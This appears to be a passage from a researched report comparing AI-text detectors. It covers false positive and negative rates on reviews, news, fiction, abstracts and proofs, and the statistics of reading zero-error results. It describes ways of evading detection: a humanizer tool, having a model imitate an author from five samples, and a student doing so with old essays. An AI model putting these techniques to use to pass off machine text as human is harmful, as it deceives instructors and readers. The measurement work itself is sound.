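About 8% of the passages had fewer than 50 words. Originality.ai rejected some of these as too short, so Jabarian and Imas compared only the other detectors on them. Pangram flagged no human-written blog or news passages of this length, but it flagged 1.9% of the Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews. GPTZero's false positive rate was between 0% and 3.3%.

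On short Amazon reviews, Pangram missed at most 1.5% of any model's passages, while GPTZero missed between 1.5% and 13.4%, depending on the model. Pangram's highest false negative rate was 22%, on news passages by Claude Opus 4. The published fractions imply that it missed two of nine passages, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 60%.

Some of the short machine passages may have been unusually easy to detect. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4 refuses to write a joke about people with dwarfism. Even so, Pangram's results are far better than those of Binoculars, which caught about a fifth of 50-token machine texts in Janga and Zhan's test.

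Jabarian and Imas also ran every machine passage through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to avoid detection. Across genres and models, Pangram missed 0% to 5% of the rewritten passages, Originality.ai missed 2% to 21%, and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%.

### Imitations of a particular author

A user can also ask the model itself for a different style. Epoch AI, a research group, tested this with the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors. Its human corpus had 495 pre-2022 passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists.

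Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read the five passages by each author and wrote a new piece in the same style. Each model then wrote another piece on the same topic from a short prompt, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This gave 297 imitations and 297 ordinary machine texts. Epoch AI used each detector's default verdict.

| Errors | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
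|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 (3.8%) |
| Ordinary machine texts missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 (0.7%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Imitations missed, of 297 | 30 (10.1%) | 32 (10.8%) | 53 (17.8%) |
| Fiction imitations missed, of 99 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Blog imitations missed, of 99 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Science imitations missed, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that the three detectors missed an average of 38 of the 297 imitations, or about 13%. Scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, though with so few texts the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 66%.

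A student could give a model five old essays in the same way. This might also make the model's text harder to distinguish from the student's earlier work, which an instructor could otherwise use as evidence.

Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return a "mixed" verdict, meaning the text is part human and part machine. Epoch AI counted this as a miss on machine text, since no passage had two authors. Counting it as a detection would lower the FNR on imitations to 6.1% for Pangram and 8.8% for GPTZero. Neither detector gave a human passage this verdict, so the FPR would stay at zero.

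On other texts, counting "mixed" verdicts as flags can also raise the false positive rate (FPR) for human writers. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero both had low FPRs when only the verdict "AI" counted as a flag. Pangram's FPR was much higher when "mixed" counted too. GPTZero also reports its confidence, and its FPR rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence levels.

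### How to read a zero

A detector that flags no human texts in a test can still have an FPR above zero. If the true FPR is p, the chance of no flags among m independent human texts is (1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest FPR compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

If the detector flags one text, the limit rises to about 4.7/m. The table gives the limit for the tests by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI, and for two larger tests.

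| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | Highest compatible FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 0.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram, threshold 0.5 | 0 of 1,992 | 0.15% |
| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 0.09% |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 0.03% |
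| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | 0.05% |

If a university checks 10,000 human-written essays, an FPR of 0.6% would mean 60 false accusations, and 0.15% would mean 15. The difference of one flag between Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 is too small to tell which has the lower FPR.

The limits assume that the texts are independent. Epoch AI took five passages from each author, and a detector that misjudges one of them may misjudge the others. If all five always got the same verdict, the test would have only 99 independent observations and the limit would rise to 3%. The limits also apply only to the kind of writing in the test, so they may not hold for student essays.

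Vendors publish even lower error rates. Pangram's technical report gives an FPR of 0.004% and a detection rate above 99% for Pangram 4 (cited in Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, *SnapJudge*, 2026). An outside test would need about 75,000 human texts, with none flagged, to confirm an FPR that low. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists other vendor claims, including GPTZero's average accuracy of 99.76% and FPR of 0.08% across four commercial domains.

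### From 0% to 100% on the same manuscripts

Janga and Zhan cite a much less reassuring result from Park and colleagues, who tested 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of academic manuscripts from before and after professional editing. On unedited manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the detectors' FPRs ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Six detectors flagged at least 88% of these manuscripts, three flagged between 17% and 25%, and four flagged fewer than 1%.

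The 13 detectors are all publicly available and include none of the commercial products above. The range also depends heavily on how Park and colleagues set the thresholds. They converted each detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 with a fixed formula and flagged everything above 0.5. For the average log-probability, this amounts to a threshold of −5. In Janga and Zhan's experiment, human texts of 200 tokens averaged −3.46 under GPT-2, with a standard deviation of 0.42. If Park and colleagues used a similar model, their threshold is more than three standard deviations below the human average, so an FPR of 99.8% is unsurprising.

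The test included no machine texts, so it gives no FNRs. The published FPRs are also not fully consistent. For the same period, the detector MAGE has an FPR of 16.7% in one table and 21.9% in another, and RADAR has 88.3% and 75.8%. These discrepancies are small compared with the full range of FPRs, but larger than many of the editing effects the paper reports.

### Rewritten abstracts and mathematical proofs

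*Large Language Model Turnover* measured both error rates on scientific abstracts. Twenty-three model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrote abstracts that the journal PNAS had published from 2009 to 2018. Each model condensed the abstract into bullet points and then expanded these into a new abstract. Pangram 3.3.2 classified 400 rewrites from each version.

Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. These figures count the label "AI-assisted" as a detection, which favors Pangram. The false negative rate also varied by subject, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences, but showed no clear trend with the rewriting model's release date.

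Running several detectors together can catch more machine-generated text but also flag more human writing. The researchers trained one RoBERTa detector for each of the 23 versions, each with a false positive rate (FPR) of about 1%, and flagged an abstract if any detector did. This caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, compared with the 21% or so expected if the detectors' errors had been independent. A single detector trained on all 23 versions caught 66% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, with an FPR of 0.8%.

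Huang and colleagues tested Pangram 4 on mathematics. They removed passages from papers written between 2019 and 2021, gave a model the rest of the paper and asked it to write the missing passage in the same style. Pangram's input was text extracted from PDF files, and extraction damages the formatting of formulas. Going by Pangram's own labels, it missed 31% of the prose and 68% of the proofs written by five leading models. At a threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 13% of the prose and 34% of the proofs.

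A threshold that was too strict for this kind of text therefore caused about half of the missed proofs. The recalibrated figures are uncertain because the threshold was set using 3,000 human passages, and an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to only three of them. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT caught 0.1% of the proofs at the same FPR, no better than flagging passages at random.

But detectors can be trained to catch machine-generated mathematical text. Huang and colleagues trained SnapJudge on images of similar passages, and it caught 92% of the proofs and 93% of the prose at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A smaller version caught 88% of the proofs, but only 81% when its training data left out text from the model being tested.

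### Tests with the models of autumn 2026

Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, published results on 1 December 2026 from using recent language models as detectors. Besides the 97% detection rate on fully machine-generated text reported earlier, they give results for a sample of 860 documents, in which they separate text written entirely by AI from text in which a model wrote, rewrote or polished a person's ideas. They count a text as AI prose if the detector estimates that AI produced at least half of it.

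| Detector | FPR on human text | Fully AI texts missed | AI prose with human ideas missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.0% | 3.5% | 18.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.4% | 1.4% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.4% | 3.5% | 21.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.3% | 4.9% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14.4% | 10.5% | 46.6% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 0.0% | 3.5% | not scored |
| ProseLens | 0.0% | 6.6% | 51.8% |

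The last column includes lightly edited human texts, which a user may not want a detector to flag anyway.

Most of these documents come from public benchmarks, which may have been in the detectors' training data. Desai and colleagues therefore also tested 200 stories that people had published or models had generated after that data ended. The machine stories included some by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the fiction in the benchmarks.

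The test also included 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model in it. The language models agreed with Pangram 4.1 on 93% to 98% of these articles and flagged as machine-written between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram called human. These flag rates aren't measured false positive rates, because nobody knows whether a person or a machine wrote each article. If Pangram and a language model both label a machine-written article human, their shared error counts as agreement.

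Claude Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date earlier than the first chatbots as proof that a text was human. When it used this reasoning on AI prose with human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. But dates seem to have had little effect on the overall results, since replacing every year with 2026 in 190 documents changed at most four verdicts for Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 4 Carbon.

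### Why the results disagree

The largest difference in FNR probably comes from how people use the model. Epoch AI and the study of rewritten abstracts both tested Pangram 3.3.2. Pangram caught all 297 texts that models had written from a short prompt, including 99 on scientific topics, but missed roughly a third of the rewritten abstracts. The abstracts were shorter, at about 250 words, but length is unlikely to be the main reason, since Pangram missed less than 1% of the 80-word reviews in Jabarian and Imas's test. A rewrite keeps much of the human original. Muse-Glimmer's rewrites were among the closest to the originals in meaning and GPT-5's were the furthest, which may be one reason Pangram caught so many more of GPT-5's.

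Detection depends more on whether the detector's training covered similar output than on how new the generator is. In Epoch AI's test, the commercial detectors missed at most 0.7% of ordinary texts from the 2026 models, and in most genres they missed no larger a share than from the 2025 models. The RoBERTa detectors trained on PNAS abstracts caught 97% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites after training on that model's output, but only 4% after training on output from Meta's earlier models.

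The choice of human texts can change the FPR just as much. Originality.ai flagged 0.3% of the novel excerpts in Jabarian and Imas's test and 10% of the fiction in Epoch AI's. Jabarian and Imas used an extremely loose threshold for novels, 0.003, which should have produced more false positives, so the threshold can't explain the difference. Their novels dated from before 2000 and came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library whose books are common in training data. Epoch AI used published short fiction from before 2022. Originality.ai may have trained on text like the novels, or its newer version may flag more fiction.

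The type of detector explains much of the remaining disagreement. OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier flagged similar shares of two very different collections, 95% of the human texts in Jabarian and Imas's test and 93% of the unedited manuscripts in Park and colleagues' test.
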